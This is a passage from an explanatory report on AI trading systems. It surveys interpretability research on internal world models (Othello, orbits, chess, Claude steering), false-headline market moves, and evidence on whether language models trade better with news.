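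The example supports the claim that programs can together produce results nobody intended. It is a weaker case for cognition, because anyone who knew the two rules could have predicted every price, just as Hayles says of the glacier. Hayles accepts that the boundary of cognition is not always sharp. The word "intention" can also mislead. The phone company's engineers intended phones to join the network, and it isn't obvious that the phone's own "intention toward" adds anything to their purpose and a mechanism that fulfils it. Hayles claims no more than this about minds, and the essay says that meaning in the human sense does not exist for nonconscious devices.

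People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects they report not seeing. Their brains represent where the objects are and use this to guide their hands, apparently without any visual experience. If a human brain can represent something without experiencing it, then finding that a network represents order-flow imbalance, the difference between buying and selling volume, is no evidence that the network feels anything.

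Rewards are also poor evidence that a program feels something like pain, even though training makes it avoid losses. Suppose a program trades for exactly 100 days and receives a reward of −5 on bad days and +3 on good ones. If its designers add 10 to every reward, it receives 5 and 13 instead. Every policy now scores 1,000 more than before, so the best policy is the same. Two programs that learned this policy, one under each scheme, would trade identically although only one of them would have received negative rewards, so a state cannot be unpleasant just because its reward is negative.

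Many philosophers hold that a being has moral status, so that its interests matter for its own sake, only if it can have good or bad experiences. On that view, the order-message network's representations are no reason for moral concern without separate evidence that it has experiences. Others think desires or agency might matter even without experience, and Dung raises this as a possible use for the agency profile. On this second view, it would matter morally whether a system wants wealth or merely tends to increase it, but the profit-trained trader's behaviour gives little reason to think it wants wealth.

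## What models of the world do current general AI systems have inside?

The language-model trader runs on a general AI system, which has much more to represent than prices, such as the firms, wars and harvests it can write about. Researchers have examined such systems with probes and steering, the same tools they used on the order-message network. Much of this work grew out of an experiment with a board game.

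In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and others trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. The list gave only the square of each move, without the colours of the discs, the board or the rules. Probes could still read the board from the network's internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity so that the probes read a different board, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the new board.

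A linear probe did poorly at labelling discs "black" or "white". In 2023, Neel Nanda and others changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe did well. Let $m$ be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black if $m \times t = 1$ and white if $m \times t = -1$. A linear probe cannot multiply two internal numbers, so it can miss the colour even when the network stores both $m$ and $t$. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a representation.

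### Places, dates and steps in an argument

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could read roughly where a place is, or when an event happened, from a general language model's activity as it processed the name. Li and colleagues say that showing the models had learned a map of places and times would take more work, since some of that map may already be present in counts of which words occur together. A good control would be to fit the same probe to such counts and measure how much better it does on the network's activity, as Acero did with summary statistics for the simulated markets.

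A probe may also find a map that plays no part in the model's answers. To test whether representations of other kinds of knowledge affect its Claude models' answers, Anthropic has replaced one representation with another partway through a calculation. In 2025, its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

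Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) extends this approach. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, either at once or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the central calculation as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

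Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first affects the second. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts to capture the activity's general effect on the model's output rather than its effect in one text. With this average, they can turn the activity in a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

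One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude's internal pattern for "spider" became active before it answered, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They also asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, each time replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

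Replacing internal activity can be misleading, though. He and Wu (2026) explain in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that an internal message may contain an intermediate fact, which later parts of a network combine with other information, or the final answer, which later parts only pass on. They distinguish these cases using invented worlds. In one, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They ask a network where the football is in the first world, but replace its internal message about who has the ball with the message from the second. The answer is "room" if the new message has no effect, "kitchen" if the network passes on the second world's answer, and "hospital" if the network combines "Bill" with his location in the first world.

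He and Wu's main network, with only 6.9 million weights, gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases. But they also trained two networks that differed only in their training data, and found that one combined facts while the other passed on answers. They could not distinguish the two by accuracy or ordinary replacement tests.

The same change produced four different answers about China, which is hard to explain if Claude was only passing on a finished answer. The later steps must at least have selected the fact needed to answer each prompt. Claude therefore has a representation of a country that it uses in several kinds of calculation.

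Claude uses that kind of representation for only some tasks. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, so something else in the network must have represented the language for that task.

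These word patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The full paper acknowledges that the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The method also produces only a list of active concepts, not a transition model. The list can include the state of a task, since the pattern for "halfway" became active while Claude counted to five, but none of these tests checked whether Claude represents what would follow from an action.

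### Systems that learn from video

Some other systems learn to predict how scenes change. The survey *World Models* names three from large companies: Meta's V-JEPA 2, which can help robots plan; Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments; and Nvidia's Cosmos, which is for robots and other machines. V-JEPA 2 belongs to a family of systems that predict an internal summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. An earlier system, MuZero, learned to play games at a superhuman level without being given the rules. It chose its moves using a learned model that predicts only what matters for planning.

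Systems like MuZero are known to have a transition model because their designers include a part that predicts the results of actions. It is harder to know how good the model is. If a ball in a generated video rolls behind a box and comes out on the other side, the system may represent the hidden ball, or it may have learned how such videos usually continue. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiments, DreamerV3 and two similar systems earned rewards with unfaithful transition models, which is a reason not to judge a model by the quality of the system's output.

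### Right orbits, wrong forces

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions before they could explain them. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's laws also cover problems that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as the path of a falling stone.

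*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. The task was to output the force on a planet, and the training data included the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. If the network already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its forces were badly wrong. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its output. They did this for five samples of solar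 systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which leaves out the distance altogether. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas better support the simpler conclusion that it did not apply the right law. If the predicted forces are just inaccurate, the best short formula could differ from sample to sample by chance.

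Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's representations of these tokens and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Such imprecise positions make it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

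They trained new networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs so the networks would learn to handle small errors. What a probe could read from each network depended on how many past positions the network received.

| Past positions in the input | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

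Two successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, and for short time steps its next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration caused by gravity and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. A network with only two positions therefore has a strong reason to calculate something like the force. A network with a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it, and these networks made the more accurate long-range predictions.

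This reply changes what the orbit experiment can prove, because a network could fail Vafa and colleagues' test of forces by having a different but accurate model of orbits, like Kepler's. However, Liu and colleagues' problem was easier, with one planet and the same Sun every time, and their evidence comes from linear probes rather than steering.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading systems of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system received 450 positions of a planet, along with a number for ten of them, and had to supply the missing numbers. The numbers were forces, but the prompt did not mention this. In the published example, the planet is 26.99 units from the Sun when the number is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The masses stay the same, so anyone who recognised Newton's law could calculate the number for the last position, 25.62 units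 away:

$$2.91 \times 10^{-5} \times \left(\frac{26.99}{25.62}\right)^2 \approx 3.23 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Most of the systems' answers were poor. Their training texts included plenty of physics, so they probably had trouble recognising that the law applied. The test used only five solar systems, and the leading AI systems of 2026 may well do better.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

Forces are specific to physics, but Vafa and colleagues' main measures work for any world with a known set of states. Their simplest world is a row of five squares with a counter that starts on square 1. The data are lists of moves, with R for right, L for left and S for stay. The lists "R" and "R, R, L" both leave the counter on square 2, while "R, R" leaves it on square 3.

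The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists. They then check which labels it gives to other lists, and repeat the process with new random labels. Four repeats might give these results:

| Moves | Final square | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Repeat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R, L | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
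| R, R | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A network **respects state** if it gives the same label to lists that end on the same square. Here, "R" and "R, R, L" agree in three repeats out of four. A network **distinguishes state** if lists that end on different squares often get different labels. With random labels, they should differ about half the time, as "R" and "R, R" do. In symbols, if $\hat m(x)$ is the network's label for list $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is the true state, the two measures are

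$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. Judging a network requires both scores, because a network that gave every input the label 0 would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish between different states.

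On the five squares, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although the move it gave the highest probability was always legal. An LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although nearly all its moves were legal.

The Othello networks were more likely to treat two different boards as the same when both allowed exactly the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move, especially a transformer. It can use the full list of moves again at every step, so it has little need to work out details of the board before they matter. A network trained on order messages might likewise treat a factory fire and a forced sale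 as the same if both made the same next message likely, even if they led to different prices a month later.

Vafa and colleagues' results also suggest that the two measures miss some of what a network has learned. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 for respecting the Othello board, slightly higher than the one already trained on Othello moves, and 0.84 for distinguishing it, which was much higher. Yet when they trained both to say whether black or white had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Predicting moves had therefore given the network information about the board that helped with a new task.

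The choice of training games also matters. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and others, 2024) compared two of the original Othello networks by forcing them into unexpected moves. The one trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The same paper tested networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. According to the summary in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), these networks predicted the next step of a route almost perfectly, but often had no coherent map of the streets and produced impossible routes after small disturbances.

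### Forcing an illegal move in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, deliberately looked for such failures. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million weights, on records of chess games. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. In ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

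An opposing program then played white against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound, and those trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in at least 97% of their games against this program.

A network trained on 16 million games between people seemed much more reliable, making an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games. But when the games began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%. Human games tend to reach a limited range of positions, and the network had apparently learned to play legally in those positions without learning rules that apply to all positions.

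When a network made an illegal move, its internal state usually contained the information about the board that ruled the move out. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to make a probe misread the board. For the networks trained on the largest sets of games to predict only the next token, more than 80% of the illegal moves that followed were also illegal on the board that the probe read. Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves made almost no difference to its soundness.

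Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by the probe has little or no causal role in most of these networks. But they read the board from the last layer, where a network has almost finished its calculation, so the same information might still have an effect in earlier layers. The result is consistent with the Othello experiments, in which changing the internal board changed the predicted moves. It shows that a probe can succeed for different reasons in different networks.

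### One model, many local models or shortcuts

At least three explanations could account for this mixture of successes and failures. A system might have one coherent model that it uses for every question about the world. It might have many local models, each working for some subjects or situations. Or it might rely on shortcuts that give the right output on a familiar task without representing the underlying state.

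Li and colleagues introduced the term "local world model" with an example from 2021. A language model read descriptions of a series of actions in a small, restricted setting, and researchers found that it internally represented how the actions had changed that setting. There was no evidence that these representations had any effect when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

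A local model and a shortcut can produce the same output on familiar tasks. Their output should differ when the system faces a new question about a familiar situation, because only the model would help answer it.

| Result | System | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One internal change alters four answers about a country | Claude, a leading system | A representation shared by several tasks |
| Changing "Spanish" to "French" leaves the continuation in Spanish | Claude | Separate representations of the same fact |
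| Legal Othello moves after forced detours | Small network trained on artificial games | A coherent model of one game |
| Accurate orbits but wrong forces | Network with 109 million weights | A shortcut, or a model of ellipses |
| Illegal chess moves that the board in the last layer rules out | Networks with 86 million weights | Shortcuts alongside a representation of the board |

The results for Claude suggest that it has partial models of the world that several tasks can share, rather than a single coherent model or a collection of unrelated shortcuts. It also seems to have more specialised processing that does not use these models. This is the best-supported answer for a leading system, but it rests mainly on Anthropic's study of its own models. The company has released code and a demonstration on openly available models, so others can test the method.

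The failures documented in most detail come from small networks, and leading systems may not share them. Leading systems train on far more varied data, and variety helped both in Othello and in Acero's simulated markets. But general language models have shown similar inconsistencies. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and others gave them logic puzzles about who sits where. When two sets of statements left the same seating plans possible, the models still gave different answers for the two sets, more than half the time, about which further statements were allowed. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models won about 11% of games in a new text-based game. Programs with the advantage of having trained on the game, with direct access to its state, won 79%.

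Some shortcuts may come from the training objective. Training a network to predict only the next token does little to make it represent two situations alike when they lead to the same place by different next steps. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained small networks to predict several steps of a route at once, and the internal states for such situations became more similar. But this training also strengthened false links. In their simplest example, one route goes from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened its link from A to D, a road that does not exist in the data, because both C and D lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the networks to match their predictions to the internal states they reached later on the route.

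Researchers could look for a local model of a company in the language-model trader by adapting Anthropic's test of France and China. They would replace the internal pattern for one carmaker with that for another, then ask the trader about the firm's products, its home country and the effect of a fire at its largest factory. If all the answers changed to match the second carmaker, the trader would have a representation of the firm that it uses for several tasks. They would also need to check the trader's orders, because Claude continued in Spanish in Anthropic's work, which shows that a system can answer questions from one representation and act on another.

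## Does an AI system that can read the news trade better for it?

Of the five example systems, only the language-model trader can read a headline. If representing firms and events helps a system trade, it should help most when news first reaches the market as words. False reports have twice moved the whole US stock market within minutes.

### Two false headlines

At 1.07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The main US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that this took $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1.12 that the tweet was false. In *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, the blogger Eric Brown reports from trading charts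 that selling began about two minutes after the tweet and that prices had recovered within six.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the selling came from programs. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) reported that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold news in a form trading algorithms could use. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) blamed "hair-trigger trading algorithms", but it was an opinion piece with rough arithmetic. If Brown's timing is right, people also had time to read the tweet and sell before prices fell.

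The false report of 7 April 2025 moved far more money. Share prices were falling because of President Donald Trump's tariffs when posts on X claimed that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. According to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), one person had apparently misinterpreted a comment by Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett. The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came from an account with about 800 followers. Larger accounts repeated the claim, CNBC broadcast it at 10.15 a.m., and Reuters, citing CNBC, had published it by 10.19.

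S&P 500 companies gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10.08 and 10.18 as a false report spread, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The White House denied the report, and by 10.41 the companies had lost $2.5 trillion. Newser's *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge* cites NBC's supposition that news-reading software "likely" picked up the claim. It also says that CNBC's presenters read the claim out while trying to explain the surge, so the rise in prices helped to spread the false report.

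The programs' mistake doesn't show that they had no idea what a tariff or the White House was, because someone can understand a sentence perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is true. People made the same mistake. Journalists repeated the 2025 claim, and The Journal reports cheers on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange.

The price moves don't even show that traders believed the reports. Suppose a real attack on the White House would have cut share prices by 10%, and traders gave the tweet a one-in-ten chance of being true. The expected fall would be 0.1 × 10% = 1%, which is about how much prices fell. A trader who was certain the tweet was false could also have sold, hoping to buy back more cheaply after others panicked.

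A system that represents events could look for other evidence that a reported event happened, which a program matching words such as "explosion" cannot do. In 2013 it could have checked whether any other news organisation had reported an explosion. In 2025 the same check would have misled it for a few minutes, because both CNBC and Reuters carried the claim. The system would have had to work out that the reports weren't independent, because Reuters was relying on CNBC, and CNBC on social media.

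### Scoring real headlines

Most news is true, and language models are good at judging whether it is good or bad for a company. An early study, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023), used ChatGPT to score headlines about individual firms. Scores from a later version, GPT-4, matched the market's initial reaction about 90% of the time. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, because it was over before an order could go through. The scores also predicted some of the price movement that followed, especially for small companies and bad news.

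That advantage shrank as more investors adopted language models. Lopez-Lira told i3 Invest, in *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working. This could happen even if the model read headlines as well as before.

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) examined which internal concepts drive such judgements. They used Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, called features. Most features are zero for any given text, and ideally each one corresponds to one concept. Chen and colleagues assigned 7,278 of the 131,072 features to 46 economic topics.

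The model read an article about the bank BNY Mellon, which had lost a client for its investment-fund services and was cutting jobs. Features for passive investing and equity markets became more active when the model was asked what the news meant for the S&P 500, and features for human resources became more active when it was asked about employment. The model was therefore doing more than giving the article a single good-or-bad score.

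The model could also fail to use what it had learned. When the prompt described a crisis caused by a housing bubble, the model forecast a rise in the interest rate on short-term US government debt, because frightened investors would rush to buy it. This is backwards, since heavy buying pushes the rate down. Chen and colleagues then strengthened a feature linked to quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds by a central bank. The model now forecast a fall and explained that central banks cut rates in a crisis. It already had this knowledge but hadn't used it when given only the prompt.

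Steering also improved a simulated trading strategy. Without steering, the model labelled 67.6% of company news alerts as good news. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment lowered this to 58.4% and raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of returns. Telling the model in words to be less optimistic made it label almost nothing as good news.

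The model's explanations of its forecasts were unreliable. Chen and colleagues asked it how much each topic mattered to its forecasts of 14 economic quantities, then compared its answers with the features' measured influence. For four of the 14, the answers did not match the measurements to a statistically significant degree. A language model's explanation of a trade is therefore weak evidence of what caused the trade.

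### Tests on years that the model has read about

Sharpe ratios above 4 are extraordinarily high, and these may be inflated. The news alerts date from 2015 to 2024, and a model trained on text from those years may have learned what happened after each alert. Chen and colleagues argue that this should affect the steered and unsteered strategies equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either ratio alone.

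Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed in *The Memorization Problem* how much a model can recall. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, could give the exact closing level of the S&P 500 on some past dates. The researchers told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter had been above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for the years before 2010 and 98.0% for the years after. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time.

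Hiding names and dates doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a statement by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. They also proved that a model's skill can't be determined from its forecasts for a period in its training data, because it may remember the right answer or give a wrong one by imitating a forecaster of the time.

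*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a check. Researchers ask the model which way a price moved, to estimate the probability $q$ that it recalls the outcome. They then fit a regression that, in simplified form, is

$$r = a + b\,s + c\,q + d\,(s \times q),$$

where $r$ is the return and $s$ is the model's forecast. If $d$ is positive, the forecasts work better where the model is more likely to recall the answer, which suggests that memory is doing some of the work.

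A test can also use information from the future by mistake if its timing is careless. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried a simple rule on 2026 data: buy for a day after good earnings news, and bet on a fall after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on them at prices set before they were published. When Wang used the correct times and the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

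### Taking the news away

Wang then tested whether news helps language models trade. Six models from four companies managed simulated portfolios chosen from 56 large US shares, in a rising market (2026), a falling one (2022) and a crash and rebound (2020). Each model received prices, indicators and recent headlines, and could trade about once a week.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to investment styles would have earned. In 2026, a rule that followed trends using moving averages, similar to this report's simplest example, earned 19.0%, compared with 12.1% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and an average of 8.1% for the best model. The rule also earned more than any model in 2020, when it returned 67.4%. It lost 5.9% in 2022, when several models did better, mainly because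 they held a lot of cash.

Wang repeated the runs for two of the models, once without headlines and once with each company's headlines replaced by another company's. If the models had profited from understanding the news, both changes should have worsened their trading results.

| Change to the news | Average change in return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points | −3.4 to +2.7 |
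| Another company's headlines | −2.2 points | −5.3 to +1.1 |

Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, although the intervals include a modest benefit. These runs also hid the companies' names, so the models couldn't easily combine a headline with what they knew about the firm. But in separate runs that showed the names, the models mostly held more shares and didn't choose them any better.

The models did distinguish important news from trivial news when buying. The five that traded actively were 1.5 to 2.8 times as likely to buy a share after good news about earnings or forecasts as after other good news. But hiding the headlines barely changed how much they sold. The models sold 31.4% of the shares they held that had recently had bad news, and 31.2% when Wang hid the headlines, so they seem to have been responding to the fall in price.

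Speed explains part of the result. For the ten companies with the most earnings news, Wang found that prices moved in the direction of the news within an hour. A trader who acted then would have made 0.41% on average after costs, but with only 143 events, the true figure could easily be zero.

### Contests with real money

Live contests avoid the problem of memory, because the models trade before the outcomes are known. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that the first season gave six leading models prices and other market data but no news. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances announced by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. A Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a later round of four contests in US technology shares. HKU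 Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a separate trial, mainly in currencies.

| Contest | Models and starting capital | Period | Returns | Results better than holding cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6, with $10,000 each | About 17 days, to 3 November 2025 | +22% (Qwen3 Max) to −59% (GPT-5) | 2 of 6 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 8, with $10,000 for each of four contests | Two weeks in late 2025 | About −33% overall | 6 of 32 |
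| HKU Business School | 10, with $100,000 each | Six weeks from April 2026 | +9.9% (Qwen) to −15.1% (DeepSeek) | At least 3 of 10 |

A program that never traded would have come third in the first season, even though holding cash is a low benchmark. A better benchmark would be the return from buying and holding the same assets.

Some losses had little to do with knowledge of the world. In Nof1's early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Several also read a list of prices in the wrong order, despite being told in the prompt that the newest came first.

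The winners are hard to interpret too. According to Azhang's announcement, which ForkLog quotes, Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests of season 1.5, with an average gain of 12%. If each result had been a coin toss, the chance that at least one of eight models would win all four would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right)^8 \approx 40\%.$$

Most results were losses, so an unskilled model had less than an even chance of winning each contest. But the four contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares, so four wins are weaker evidence than they would be from separate periods.

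Two weeks would be too short for even a good trader to prove their skill. If a trader's yearly Sharpe ratio is $S$, the expected strength of the evidence after $T$ years, measured in standard errors, is roughly $S\sqrt{T}$. For a respectable ratio of 0.5, that is 0.5 × √(1/26) ≈ 0.1 after two weeks. Such a trader would beat a safe investment in about 54% of two-week periods, barely more often than someone guessing. Reaching the usual standard of 2 standard errors would take 16 years. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

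Larger samples have been no more encouraging. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) analysed two groups of agents trading cryptocurrencies over about six months, including 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices.

Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more successful case in *Inside the Trading Loop*. Their system's practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But this is weak evidence about language models, because the account ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the models' judgements. The account's largest fall from a peak was also greater than the fund's.

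### Knowing a company and beating its price

A system can have a lot of information about companies and still trade badly. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha tests whether models can predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. HKU Business School found that the models with the best scores in its reasoning tests were not necessarily the best traders.

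The reason is that a trader makes money only by knowing something that the price doesn't already reflect. If $V$ is what a share will turn out to be worth, $I$ is the trader's information, $P$ is the price and $c$ is the cost of trading, the expected profit from buying is

$$E(V \mid I) - P - c.$$

Suppose a fire destroys a factory, and a language model correctly estimates that the company's shares are now worth 92 instead of 100. A trader who could sell at 100 before anyone else reacted would gain 8 a share, before costs. But if other traders have read the same report, the price is already 92. However well the model understands the fire, a trader who acts on its estimate at that price can expect to lose the cost of the trade.

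A market maker, by contrast, can earn the spread without representing a factory. Moret and Lillo's simulated market maker made a profit trading a share with no company behind it. Trading on real order flow is harder, and the order-message network's forecasts were too weak to show a profit after costs.

Trading profit is therefore a poor measure of how well a system represents the world. The language-model trader can distinguish a factory fire from a forced sale, which the moving-average rule cannot do. Yet Wang's trend-following rule earned more than the models in two of three periods. Those profits don't show that the rule represented anything about the world, since it may have held the right shares in a rising market.

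These results may not hold for better models, since Wang's were small or mid-sized and the contests used models from 2025 and early 2026. Better systems might profit by finding facts that other investors have missed, or by combining public facts in new ways, until competitors learn to do the same. The public may also be slow to hear of any success. The blog magis, in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random", but argues that anyone whose system worked would have good reason to keep quiet.

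## Do current AI systems understand what they represent?

The language-model trader can write a correct paragraph about what a share is, but that doesn't show that it understands shares, since nobody thinks an encyclopedia understands the shares it describes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea, accepted by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Someone who understands why a company's shares fell after a factory fire, rather than just remembering that they did, can also work out what would have happened if the company had owned ten other factories. To talk about the fire, they also need words that connect to actual factories and fires.

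The economist Markus Brunnermeier has proposed a definition that covers the first two of these requirements, grasping connections and applying them to new cases. For Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a system understands something only relative to a question. The question specifies a set $\mathcal{I}$ of changes to the world that the answer must survive, and an acceptable error $\varepsilon$. Let $a(M, i)$ be the answer that the system's representation $M$ gives after change $i$. The system understands if, for every correct and more detailed representation $M'$,

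$$\lVert a(M, i) - a(M', i) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{I}.$$

In words, knowing more about the underlying causes would make no difference that matters.

In the earlier market, good news causes both heavy buying and price rises. If a program represents only the 70% chance of a rise on days of heavy buying, its forecasts are correct as long as nothing changes. On days when an index fund buys without regard to the news, the chance is 50%, so the program's forecast is 20 percentage points too high. The program understands the market well enough to forecast prices under the usual conditions, but not when the buying has a different cause.

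This definition doesn't require knowledge of every detail. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and the explanation of how it works, published in 1971, did not change how doctors prescribed it. We can use the definition to refute a claim to understand but never to confirm one, because another detail might always change the answer.

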